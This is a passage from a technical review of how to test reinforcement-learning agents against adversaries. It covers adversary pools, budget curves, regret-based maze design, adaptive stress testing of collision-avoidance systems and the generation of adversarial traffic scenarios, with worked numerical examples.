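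| Preparation of the spacecraft | Reached goal and returned | Reached goal only | Never reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional path planner | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Stationary obstacles only | 7.3% | 34.0% | 58.7% |
| One learned adversary | 26.0% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| Two learned adversaries | 36.5% | 28.0% | 35.5% |
| Two adversaries trained to differ | 48.5% | 22.5% | 29.0% |

In the last row, the adversaries' training included a term that encouraged them to choose different actions, so that they would not settle on the same tactic. Without the special output layer that Mehlman and Falco designed for this, the success rate was 40%. Most of the percentages are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 test episodes. With that many episodes, the gap between 48.5% and 36.5% would be about two and a half standard errors, and the gap between 48.5% and 40% would be less than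 two.

This is better evidence than the DigitFlip test that training against varied adversaries helps with unfamiliar ones, because the scripted pursuers did not come from the training procedure. But the same two pursuers appear together in every episode, so the pool amounts to a single opponent. Mehlman and Falco don't report how often the spacecraft completes the round trip with no pursuers, or how often the best possible pilot would succeed, so the 48.5% could be close to the limit or far below it.

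*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger test. Its agents move through simulated three-dimensional worlds and receive a goal such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The other players have their own goals, which may conflict or coincide with the agent's. The test set combines each of 1,678 world-game pairs with each of seven co-players, for 11,746 tasks. One co-player does nothing, one acts at random, and the other five had trained on simpler versions of the tasks.

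The score starts from the number of time steps for which the agent's goal is satisfied, so it isn't a success rate. For each goal g, Stooke and colleagues define the agent's performance as

perf(π | g) = the minimum, over co-players and their goals, of the agent's average return across worlds.

They divide this by an estimate of the best achievable value and report percentiles across goals, from the lowest to the median. They argue that an average over tasks hides failures confined to a small part of the task space, while the single worst task can't show progress if some tasks are impossible. Taking the worst co-player for each goal and keeping the spread over goals is a compromise between the two. Unlike in an average, an easy co-player can't raise the score. The minimum can still hide failures that occur in only a few worlds, because each co-player's return is averaged over worlds.

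The most damaging co-player in these games is not necessarily the most skilled. If two players have to move an object together, a partner that does nothing may be the worst one. The trained co-players came from earlier, simpler stages of the project, so they were held out without having passed any test of how well they could interfere.

Driving simulators can test agents among road users who were held out of training and mean no harm. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) compares agents driving among their own copies with the same agents driving among recorded human traffic. The paper reports that, among copies, agents trained by plain self-play reached their goals about as often as agents also trained to stay close to human driving, whose goal rate was 93.35%. Among recorded human drivers, whom neither group had met, the human-like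 agents' goal rate was 11% better, a difference that a test with copies alone would have missed.

Copies of the agent are lenient opponents because they give way when it expects them to. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) lists excessive reliance on the cooperation of other vehicles among the failures of its self-play policies. Recorded traffic, by contrast, is too harsh a test. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) notes that recorded cars can't react, so one may drive into the agent from behind, and that some of these collisions are unavoidable however well the agent drives. The paper therefore reports collisions that were the agent's fault separately.

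### Choosing the members of a pool

An agent's rank can depend on which opponents it faces. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the two-player card game Exploding Kittens, which is scored by wins. Some agents practised partly against fixed outside opponents, and others mainly against versions of themselves. Those that practised against outside opponents were the hardest for a random player, a rule-based program and two language models to beat. In a playoff among 20 trained agents, however, they finished 17.7th on average, so testing with only one of these pools would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing with the other.

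The ranking also depends on how results are counted. In a round robin of 50 agents, the agent that won the most games came eighth by number of opponents beaten, because many of its wins were against weak players. Among the top 20, 15% of all groups of three formed a cycle in which each agent beat one of the other two and lost to the other. When results are circular, adding or removing a single opponent can change which agent comes first.

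Duplicate adversaries distort an average in a similar way. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time against adversary X and 20% against Y, and agent B succeeds 60% of the time against each. B has the higher average, 60% to 55%. If the pool instead contains Y and three adversaries nearly identical to X, A leads by 72.5% to 60%. Six adversaries from one training procedure, as in the DigitFlip test, could easily include such near-copies.

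Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, propose to fix this by weighting the results. Their method, Nash averaging, treats the table of scores as a game in which one player chooses agents and the other chooses tasks, and takes the weights from the game's equilibrium. Copies of a task then share its weight instead of adding to it, so including everything does no harm. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that a later extension to games with more players doesn't guarantee this property, which could matter for tests with several adversaries at once. The weights also depend on which agents are compared, and no weighting can make up for a kind of adversary the pool lacks.

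It may be better to choose a varied pool from the start. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), which tests how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners, notes that partners can behave differently and still call for the same response. It trains an approximate best response to each candidate and picks the set of partners whose best responses differ most. The same idea applies to adversaries. If one detour gets past two blockers, the second adds almost nothing to the test, even if it moves in a different style, whereas a blocker that guards the detour adds a lot.

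Testers also have to keep the pool unfamiliar to the agent. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of tests for groups of agents, lets developers train in the test environments as much as they like but never with the test co-players, so a low score points to unfamiliar co-players rather than an unfamiliar environment. Stooke and colleagues also used a separate validation set to guide training, to avoid fitting their agents to the test indirectly. The validation and test sets shared only two co-players, one that does nothing and one that moves at random.

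## Keeping the task solvable under strong interference

Every agent scores zero on an unsolvable test, so a tester must choose the adversary's strength as well as its type.

A test can include unsolvable episodes even without an adversary. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) pairs randomly generated layouts with randomly generated tasks. When the generator drew the two independently, only 3–4% of the pairs were solvable, compared with about 85% when it chose each task to fit its layout. Even a perfect agent would score at most 4% on the independently drawn pairs, so a score of 3% there could be excellent.

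### Budget curves

A budget curve shows an agent's success rate at several strengths of interference, from none up to a level at which every agent fails. The table gives invented curves for two agents, along with the highest success rate any agent could achieve at each strength.

| Strength | Best attainable | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
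| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A is ahead by 7 percentage points at strength 1, and B is ahead by 30 at strength 3. At strength 4 the gap is 3 points, because even the best possible agent nearly always fails. Good agents all succeed at the weak end of the range and all fail at the strong end, so a tester who picks one strength near either end will see little difference between agents that differ a lot in the middle.

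The tester can also use the curve to check the adversary. If the budget is an upper limit, an adversary with a larger budget can still use every attack that fits a smaller one, so worst-case success can't rise as the budget grows. If the measured curve rises, the search at the larger budget missed an attack found at the smaller one. The tester can correct the curve by rerunning the smaller-budget adversary under the larger budget.

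Lee and Lee provide a real example from pole balancing, where the controller has to keep poles up rather than reach a goal. In the harder of their two tasks, the cart carries two poles joined end to end, and a steady sideways force pushes the upper one. Controllers trained with Lee and Lee's own method never let the poles fall at forces up to 2, but did so in 8% of episodes at force 4 and 78% at force 6. For the other five methods in the main comparison, the rates were 54–100% at force 4 and 87–100% at force 6. The lead over the next-best method shrank from 46 percentage points to 9.

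At force 6, these controllers perform close to the lowest possible level, but the task is still solvable. Every episode starts from almost the same position, and the controllers trained with Lee and Lee's method stayed up for the full 200 steps in 22% of episodes.

### Leaving a fraction of the reward attainable

An attack strength that is reasonable at one point in an episode can be far too high at another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an adversary can hide nearly everything the agent sees and the agent can still recover. The same attack on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains. If another route is only slightly worse, strong attacks near the bridge train the agent to take it. If the bridge is the only way across, attacks there have to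 be weak enough for some agent to cross.

Other methods penalise large disturbances, limit how quickly they can change, or strengthen them when the agent is doing well. Schott and colleagues argue that none of these takes account of how critical the agent's current position is. Their own rule does. For a given state and action, let Q₀ be the highest return any agent could expect from there without interference, and let Q_w be the highest any agent could expect against the worst attack in the budget. An attack is α-reward-preserving at that point if an agent adapted to it could still expect a return of at least

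Q_w + α(Q₀ − Q_w).

Suppose the return is the probability of reaching the goal, with Q₀ = 0.9 and Q_w = 0.1. With α = 0.6, an agent that adapts to the attack must still be able to succeed with probability at least 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. Setting α to 0 permits every attack in the budget, and setting it to 1 permits only attacks that an adapted agent could overcome completely. Even those attacks can defeat an unprepared agent. For example, Chen and colleagues' script would do so on an open floor by turning every movement command by 90 degrees.

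The choice of α also determines how much an agent should give up for safety. Under the harshest attacks the rule permits, switching to a safer option is worthwhile roughly when the gain in worst-case value exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in undisturbed value. With α = 0.6, a detour that lowers the undisturbed success rate by 0.10 is worthwhile if it raises the worst-case rate by more than 0.15. Schott and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid with one rewarded goal and some penalty cells. An agent that planned for the full worst case avoided the path to the goal, while one that planned with α = 0.3 took it.

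In larger tasks these values are unknown, so the method estimates them. It takes the direction of each attack from an existing method and chooses only the strength:

1. Keep a reference copy of the agent that lags slightly behind the agent in training.
2. Train networks to predict the copy's return under no attack, under constant attack at full strength, and under an attack of any given strength now followed by reward-preserving attacks.
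3. Put the first two predictions into the formula to get a threshold.
4. Try 40 strengths, starting at the maximum and reducing by a quarter each time, and find the largest one whose predicted return still meets the threshold.
5. Draw the actual strength at random, so that it exceeds that limit only 1% of the time.

The limit is high on open ground, where the predicted return hardly falls as the attack gets stronger, and low on the bridge, where the return falls steeply. Because of the random draw in the last step, the average attack strength is only about a fifth of the limit.

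Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a locomotion task scored by reward, and attacked only the observations. They took an agent that had trained for 20 million steps without interference, trained it for 30 million more under attack, and tested the resulting agents at a range of attack strengths. Agents trained at one constant strength were robust mainly at that strength and did poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training at random strengths made agents robust across a wider range. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across the whole range, and α = 0.6 gave the best results, beating training at random strengths at every attack strength and without an attack. In tests with other attacks, some agents trained for a particular strength did slightly better at that strength.

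The evidence for α = 0.6 is limited. Each setting had three training runs, and Schott and colleagues chose α and two strength limits based on test results, while the simpler methods had only one setting to tune. The test attacks were also simple calculations at each step, and adversaries trained against each finished agent could reduce the agents' rewards much further. The result for constant strengths matters most to testers because it means an agent tested only at its training strength may look far more robust than it is.

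Schott and colleagues use their rule for training, but it could also set the strength of a test. If every attack in the test leaves a success rate of 0.58 attainable and an agent scores 0.35, its success rate is at least 0.23 lower than it had to be. The tester would need a different reference, though, because using a copy of the agent under test to set the strength would give each agent a different test. It would be fairer to freeze the attack and train a separate agent against it. The attack is acceptable if that agent reaches 0.58. Otherwise, either the attack is too strong or the training failed. Passing this check shows only what an agent can do after training against the attack, which may be more than any agent could do when first facing it.

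### Regret

Another remedy is to score the agent by its regret, which is the best attainable score minus the agent's score under the same interference. In the table of budget curves, agent A's regret is 0.05 at strength 1, 0.50 at strength 3 and zero at strength 5. An adversary that minimises A's score would choose strength 5, where every agent fails, but one that maximises A's regret would choose strength 3, where a much better score is attainable.

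Low regret and high worst-case success are different aims, even if every case is solvable. In the two-route example, the best attainable success rate is 0.80 when the left route is blocked and 0.90 when the right route is blocked. The largest regret is 0.60 for an agent that always goes left, 0.50 for one that always goes right and 0.32 for agent M, which goes left with probability 4/11. Raising that probability to 5/11 reduces the largest regret to 0.27, the lowest possible, but also reduces worst-case success from 0.58 to 0.53.

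*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses regret to train maze-solving agents. Its method, PAIRED, trains three networks together: an adversary that designs mazes, a protagonist agent that the researchers want to improve, and an antagonist agent that helps the adversary.

1. The designer places the starting point, the goal and then the walls, one block at a time.
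2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The designer and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If the designer walls off the goal, both agents score zero and the designer gets no reward, so it is rewarded only for mazes the antagonist can solve. If faster solutions also score higher, the designer gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. The mazes therefore start easy and get harder as the protagonist improves.

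Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret leads to a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the rewards meet one condition. Rewards must vary less among successes, and less among failures, than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. An all-or-nothing reward meets this condition, but a reward of 1 for a fast success, 0.1 for a slow one and 0 for failure doesn't, because successes vary by 0.9 and the gap is only 0.1. Maximising the worst-case score has no such guarantee, since a single unsolvable maze gives every policy the same worst case.

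The researchers compared PAIRED with a designer that only minimised the agent's reward and one that placed everything at random, then tested the agents on mazes designed by a person. The agents saw only the area around them and had to find the goal, so they were not strictly goal-conditioned, but the scores measure how often they reached it.

| How the designer chose training mazes | Labyrinth | Maze |
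|---|---|---|
| To maximise regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |
| To minimise the agent's reward | 10% | 0% |
| At random | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from five agents with ten trials each, so 18% is nine successes in 50 trials. One or two of the agents could account for all nine, so the ranking is more convincing than the exact rates.

A second experiment shows how a worst-case adversary can ruin training. On the locomotion task Hopper, the adversary twisted the joints with a force that rose from 10% to 100% of the agent's own strength. Once the force reached 100%, the reward-minimising adversary drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training. The regret-maximising adversary had the same force available but kept the task feasible.

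### Problems with estimating regret

True regret requires the score of the best possible agent, but PAIRED uses the antagonist's score instead. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that both agents may fail at first on a case that is hard but solvable. The estimated regret is then zero, as it is for an impossible case, so neither the designer nor the antagonist has an incentive to pursue it.

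Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found two further problems. The designer had to set more than 169 values before getting any feedback on a maze, and it often settled too early on a narrow range of designs. The protagonist could also fall permanently behind the antagonist. In a car-racing task, the designer kept producing simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't, and after 5 million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive plain round ones.

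Mediratta and colleagues tried giving the networks a bonus for varied choices so they would keep exploring, and had the protagonist copy some of the antagonist's behaviour. The table shows success rates on 12 test mazes, for five agents with 100 episodes each. Robust PLR, the main competing method, generates mazes at random and trains on the ones with the highest estimated regret.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze | Mean of 12 mazes |
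|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 27% | 0% | 24% |
| PAIRED with exploration bonus | 28% | 11% | 45% |
| PAIRED with copying | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| PAIRED with both | 77% | 26% | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 66% | 40% | 64% |

With both changes, PAIRED roughly matched Robust PLR. Copying helped only when combined with the bonus, and in a version with up to 60 wall blocks, the bonus worked best without copying. Evidently, a designer trained to maximize regret can still produce a poor range of difficulties if its training goes badly.

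Methods such as Robust PLR have no antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own results. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* why the usual estimates favour mazes that are too easy. One estimate is high when the agent does better than its value network predicted, but on a hard maze the agent is more likely to do worse than predicted. The other compares the agent's best attempt with its predicted return, so it is high only if at least one attempt goes well.

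Mead and colleagues instead look for lost opportunities. Suppose an agent starts a maze with a 30% chance of success, reaches a spot from which its chance is 80%, then wanders off and fails. If the maze contains no randomness, another agent could reach the same spot and continue from there, so a success rate of at least 80% was attainable and the regret was at least 50 percentage points. A value network estimates these chances and may greatly overestimate them for an impossible maze, so the method gives a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved. Mead and colleagues also build each maze while the agent explores it, which gives the designer feedback on each part. The combination produced better agents than earlier methods, especially in large mazes.

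*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses "learnability" instead of estimated regret, citing a 2024 finding that the two usual regret estimates correlate poorly with learnability. If an agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails. A tester can use it to quickly find the middle of an agent's budget curve. But learnability is zero both for an impossible level and for one that the agent always fails but a better agent could solve. Mead and colleagues' rule for unsolved mazes also gives both a score of zero.

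### When nobody knows which cases are solvable

So and colleagues address this uncertainty directly in avoid problems, where the agent must stay out of forbidden states, such as collisions. The agent either succeeds or fails, so the results are closer to success rates than locomotion rewards are, although most of the tasks have no goal to reach. In their driving example, an adversary that picks the weather and the starting speed could choose a snowstorm in which any car would lose its grip. Every driver then gets the same worst-case score, and an agent that trains only on that case never learns to drive in good weather.

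The method relies on the fact that, if the simulator contains no randomness, one safe run proves that a case is feasible, whereas a crash may only mean that the agent drove badly. It keeps a list of every case the agent has handled safely, and trains a classifier on that list and on recent runs to predict which other cases are feasible. Cases on the list count as feasible even if the agent now fails them. If the list and the recent runs are weighted equally, a case that the agent once handled but now always fails gets a predicted feasibility of 50%, while an impossible case gets zero because no run on it can be safe.

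The agent then practises on a mixture of ordinary cases, cases that the classifier doesn't yet consider feasible, and feasible cases that the agent currently handles worst. The last group works like a worst-case adversary that may choose only solvable cases. The method's agents stayed safe in over 50% more of the hard cases than agents trained by the best earlier method. Agents trained against an unrestricted worst-case adversary came second on hard cases in three of five tasks, but lost more of the easy cases than agents trained by any other method.

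The scoring rule may be more useful to testers than the training method. So and colleagues score each agent only on cases that at least one agent in the study handled safely. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, 600 of which were solved by at least one agent, and the agent under test solves 540. Its score is 90% instead of 54%. If a new agent later solves another 100 cases, the score drops to 77% (540 of 700), although the agent under test hasn't changed. The score is an upper bound on the agent's success rate over all solvable cases, and it is comparable only between agents scored on the same list. Testers of goal-reaching agents could apply this rule to every combination of goal and interference strength. They should also report how many combinations no agent solved, since some of those may be hard rather than impossible. If outcomes are partly random, a single success shows only that success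 is possible, so testers would have to repeat each case.

### Making force expensive for the adversary

Lee and Lee don't try to decide which cases are solvable. Instead, they train the adversary to maximise a ratio:

expected total cost to the controller ÷ expected total squared force.

An adversary that maximises this ratio gains from pushing harder only if the controller's cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared force. For example, making every push 10% stronger raises the squared force by 21%, so the adversary gains only if the cost rises by more than 21%. The controller still learns to reduce its cost, and the ratio helps it only by making the adversary more restrained.

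On the two-pole task, controllers trained this way averaged a cost of 2.63 at force 4, compared with 5.13 for controllers trained against an ordinary adversary with the same force limit. At force 6, the costs were 7.29 and 8.01. On the easier one-pole task, the ordinary adversary produced the lower average cost at force 6, 28.48 against 34.14, but that difference is within the variation between training runs. Lee and Lee suggest that restraint helps most where an unrestrained adversary would leave the controller unable to recover.

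They also trained controllers under a random force to test whether the adversary needs to learn. On the two-pole task, random force gave better results than the other five methods at forces up to 2, but the ratio did better still, with a cost of 0.62 at force 2 compared with 2.54 for random force. On the one-pole task, random-force training did worse than training with no interference, with a cost of 41.01 at force 6 compared with 28.76.

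This comparison doesn't show whether learning is necessary, because the forces differed in strength. The random force had a standard deviation of 3, while the one-pole adversary could push with at most 2.5, which the random force would exceed about 40% of the time. Lee and Lee also appear to have drawn a new random force at every step, which made it a weaker baseline than a random force held for the whole episode.

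One drawback of using the ratio as a test score is that an adversary can make it arbitrarily large by pushing less and less, because a controller has some cost even when nothing disturbs it. Lee and Lee limit this effect during training by adding constants to the calculation. A tester who wants one number for how much force an agent can withstand could instead report the lowest strength at which the success rate falls to 50%. In the table of budget curves, agent A reaches 50% between strengths 2 and 3, and agent B reaches it at strength 3. The best possible agent would still succeed 70% of the time at strength 3.

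## Keeping the interference realistic

An adversary can leave the goal within reach and still interfere in ways that would never happen outside the simulator. A tester who wants to predict how an agent will perform in use must also check whether the interference is realistic. Researchers use "realistic" for three different properties.

### Possible, likely, or typical of an opponent

At a minimum, realistic interference must be physically possible. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a useless test in which a 50-kilogram robot is pushed with a force of 10,000 newtons, which would accelerate it at about 20 times the rate of free fall. Limits on the size of a disturbance and how fast it can change rule out such cases.

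Interference can be possible but highly improbable. A gust may come from the left at any moment, but the wind is very unlikely to blow from the left every time a robot nears a ledge and at no other time. Because each gust is ordinary on its own, the tester needs a probability model of the environment, as well as limits on each disturbance, to judge how likely the whole sequence is.

When a person causes the interference, realism also depends on that person's aims and knowledge. Someone walking through a warehouse usually wants to get past the robot, not to stop it. A thief may want to stop it, but probably can't read the robot's network weights or practise against a copy of it for millions of episodes. An adversary trained to minimise the robot's success rate is therefore a poor model of both people.

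These properties are distinct from solvability. Suppose an adversary teleports a block 10 centimetres away from its target once per episode. The agent can push it back if enough steps remain, so the task is solvable, but the interference is unrealistic because real blocks don't teleport.

A realistic test can also be too easy to reveal differences between agents. Shi and colleagues pushed a simulated four-legged robot in four ways based on standard tests, such as a constant push or a short impact, with at most 100 newtons along each axis. None of these made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. Under the same force limit, an adversary trained against the robot made it fall every time. Two controllers with perfect scores on the standard tests could therefore differ greatly under the trained adversary.

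### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are also likely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, start from a probability model p(xₜ | sₜ), which gives the likelihood of each disturbance xₜ when the simulator is in state sₜ. Among all sequences of disturbances that end in failure, the method looks for the one that maximises

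p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T).

A reinforcement learning adversary can carry out this search if its reward has three parts:

- at each ordinary step, log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is very negative for an unlikely disturbance;
- at the end of an episode in which the system fails, a bonus;
- at the end of any other episode, a penalty of −d, where d measures how far the system was from failing.

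Adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the adversary first learns to cause a failure and then to cause it in the most likely way. For a goal-conditioned agent, failure would mean ending the episode without reaching the goal, and d could be the number of steps left when the agent reached it.

Suppose that random pushes follow a bell curve with a mean of zero, and that we measure them in standard deviations. A push of size x then has a log-likelihood of −x²/2, plus a constant that is the same for every push. An agent falls if a single push reaches 4, or if four pushes in a row add up to 6. One push of 4, with no push at the other steps, has a log-likelihood of −4²/2 = −8. Four pushes of 1.5 have 4 × (−1.5²/2) = −4.5. The difference is 3.5, and e^3.5 is about 33, so the path with four moderate pushes is about 33 times as likely. (The constants cancel because both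 paths have the same number of steps.)

Adaptive stress testing finds plausible examples of failure, but it does not estimate how often failures happen, because the likelihood of one exact path isn't the probability of failing. In this example the two happen to agree fairly well. Four given pushes add up to at least 6 with a probability of about 0.13%, while a given push reaches 4 with a probability of about 0.003%. But if the agent fell only when each of the four pushes reached 1.5, the likeliest path would be the same as before, with the same score of −4.5, while the probability of such a fall would be only 0.002%, less than for the single large push.

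Lee and colleagues tried the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. This tests collision avoidance rather than goal-reaching. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instructions to follow, and its probability model came from radar records of US airspace. They counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. With the same computing time, plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

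Some of these failures were more useful than others. In several three-aircraft encounters, the system gave all three pilots the same instruction, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. This was a known flaw in how the aircraft coordinate, which the developers were working on. Other near-collisions required a pilot to climb or dive suddenly towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these to be even rarer than their model implied, because the simulation left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. The "most likely" failure is only as realistic as the probability model used to find it. The score also doesn't account for the starting position, and in one case it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached it.

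The same search can compare two systems that both rarely fail. It runs both from the same start and rewards disturbances that make one fail and not the other. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths for each. They found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS, the older system. Because paths from the same start may be nearly identical, the number of starting situations that led to these failures is more informative. It was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS.

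*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The adversary controlled the pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors. In two of the three scenarios, a pedestrian was to blame for the collision, and the researchers note that such cases don't tell a designer what to fix. In the third, the pedestrian kept walking and the car was at fault, because it ignored people until they stepped into the road. This failure was also the most likely of the three by the adversary's own score. The researchers suggest counting only collisions that are the car's fault, although that requires a formal definition of blame.

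Koren and colleagues' reward replaces the log-likelihood with −log(1 + M), where M is a disturbance's distance from its average in standard deviations. In the example with pushes, one push of 4 has a penalty of log 5, or 1.6, while four pushes of 1.5 have a total penalty of 4 × log 2.5, or 3.7. The adversary would therefore choose the single large push, although it is the less likely path. Anyone who uses such a shortcut should recalculate the true likelihood of the failures the adversary finds.

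Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that an adversary rewarded for likely behaviour may also learn to take only likely actions and never reach a failure. Testers often avoid this by adding a hint, such as the distance between car and pedestrian, but a similar hint may not be available for other tasks. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems with little feedback. It found failures without the hint in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

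### Driving among interfering vehicles

A self-driving car has to reach its destination among vehicles that get in its way, so researchers who test such cars face a conflict between making tests hard and keeping them realistic. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) says the central challenge of this kind of testing is to expose failures while staying plausible. According to *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), purely adversarial training can produce unrealistic driving, while strict realism can weaken the attack.

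One solution is to make dangerous events more frequent in the test and then correct for this in the score. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used recorded driving to train simulated drivers that test a car much faster without biasing the result. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, the training leaves out the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments that demand a reaction, such as another driver running a red light.

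The correction is called importance sampling. Each event in the test counts with the weight

probability in ordinary traffic ÷ probability in the test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another driver cuts in dangerously in 1 of 10,000 ordinary encounters, that the car crashes in 20% of those cases, and that it never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is 1 in 50,000 encounters. If the test makes half of all encounters dangerous, 1,000 encounters produce about 100 crashes. To correct for this, each crash counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash, which gives 0.02 crashes per 1,000 encounters and matches the true rate. With dangerous cut-ins at their ordinary frequency, a tester would need about 5 million encounters to see 100 crashes. Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of between 1,000 and 100,000 times.

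This result is an average over ordinary traffic, not a worst case, and it depends on the traffic model. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common in reality as in the model, the estimated crash rate in the example is one tenth of the true rate.

Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, instead restrict what an interfering car may do. Twice a second, their method chooses its next move as follows:

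1. A network trained on recorded traffic ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning by how probable they are.
2. The method keeps only the 20 most probable.
3. A second network estimates whether the car under test could still avoid a crash after each of them.
4. Among the moves that leave an escape, the method picks the one that brings the two cars closest together.

Cui and colleagues measured three things on 1,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The collision rate is the share of scenes with a crash when the tested car replays its recorded route and can't react. The solution rate is the share of scenes that a planner that can react gets through safely. The divergences compare the interfering car's speeds and accelerations with the recorded ones, and a value of zero means the distributions are the same. The table gives these measures as the method considers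 more of the improbable moves.

| Moves considered | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

With 10 moves, the driving is the most realistic, but the interfering car usually misses even a car that can't react. With 20 moves, the interference is far more dangerous and almost as realistic. Beyond 20 moves, the collision rate hardly rises, while the speed divergence more than triples. The planner still gets through 80% of the scenes with 100 moves, so most of them are solvable even though the interfering car drives unlike the recorded cars.

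Interference can also resemble recorded driving closely and still leave the tested car in situations it can't handle. When Cui and colleagues removed the check for an escape, the solution rate fell from 86.5% to 52.7%, but the speed divergence rose only from 0.161 to 0.187. A tester therefore needs separate checks for realism and solvability.

Cui and colleagues also compared their method with *Adv-BMT* (2025), which had a higher collision rate (91.5%) but a solution rate of only 32.4%. They conclude that most of its collisions are unavoidable. That conclusion is too strong, because a crash shows only that this planner failed. The comparison may also favour their method, since a third of the data used to train the escape network came from runs with the same planner. *Adv-BMT* acknowledges that its competitors had slightly more realistic speeds and accelerations, and describes this as a trade-off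 with diversity.

Matching speeds and accelerations is a narrow test of realism, because a driver who rams another car smoothly and at a normal speed could pass it. Researchers disagree about what else to count. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) measures how often the interfering car leaves the road and treats a high rate as a sign of poor realism. *RCG* (2025) does not penalise leaving the road, because cars often do so in real crashes. Both choices are defensible, since the first compares the interference with ordinary driving and the second with driving just before an accident.

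None of these figures measures whether the car reaches its destination. A car that parks at the roadside avoids most collisions, so a test of goal-reaching should also report how often the car arrives.

### Learned disturbances on a real robot

Even plausible interference may work only because of a quirk in the simulator, and the best check is to repeat it on hardware. Shi and colleagues did this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its neural network controller had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The robot's task was to follow speed commands, and the researchers counted falls rather than goals reached.

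The adversary could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify the robot's reading of its tilt and heading by up to 3 degrees, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. Each could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. An ordinary learned adversary tends to switch back and forth between extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do, so the researchers also added a training penalty that made this adversary's output smoother.

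With these limits, an adversary never made the robot fall with only one of the three channels, but it could with any two. Testing the channels one at a time would have missed the weakness.

For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues used only false commands and false readings, because they could not reproduce the pushes accurately. When the readings could be off by up to 3 degrees, the attack made the robot lose its balance both in simulation and in reality. The researchers stopped the real trials just before the robot fell, to avoid damage. When they scaled the false readings down to 2 degrees, the attack failed in both settings. The failure found in simulation therefore also occurred on the real robot, and it took roughly the same size of error to cause. This doesn't show that errors of 2 degrees are safe, since an adversary trained with that limit might find a different attack.

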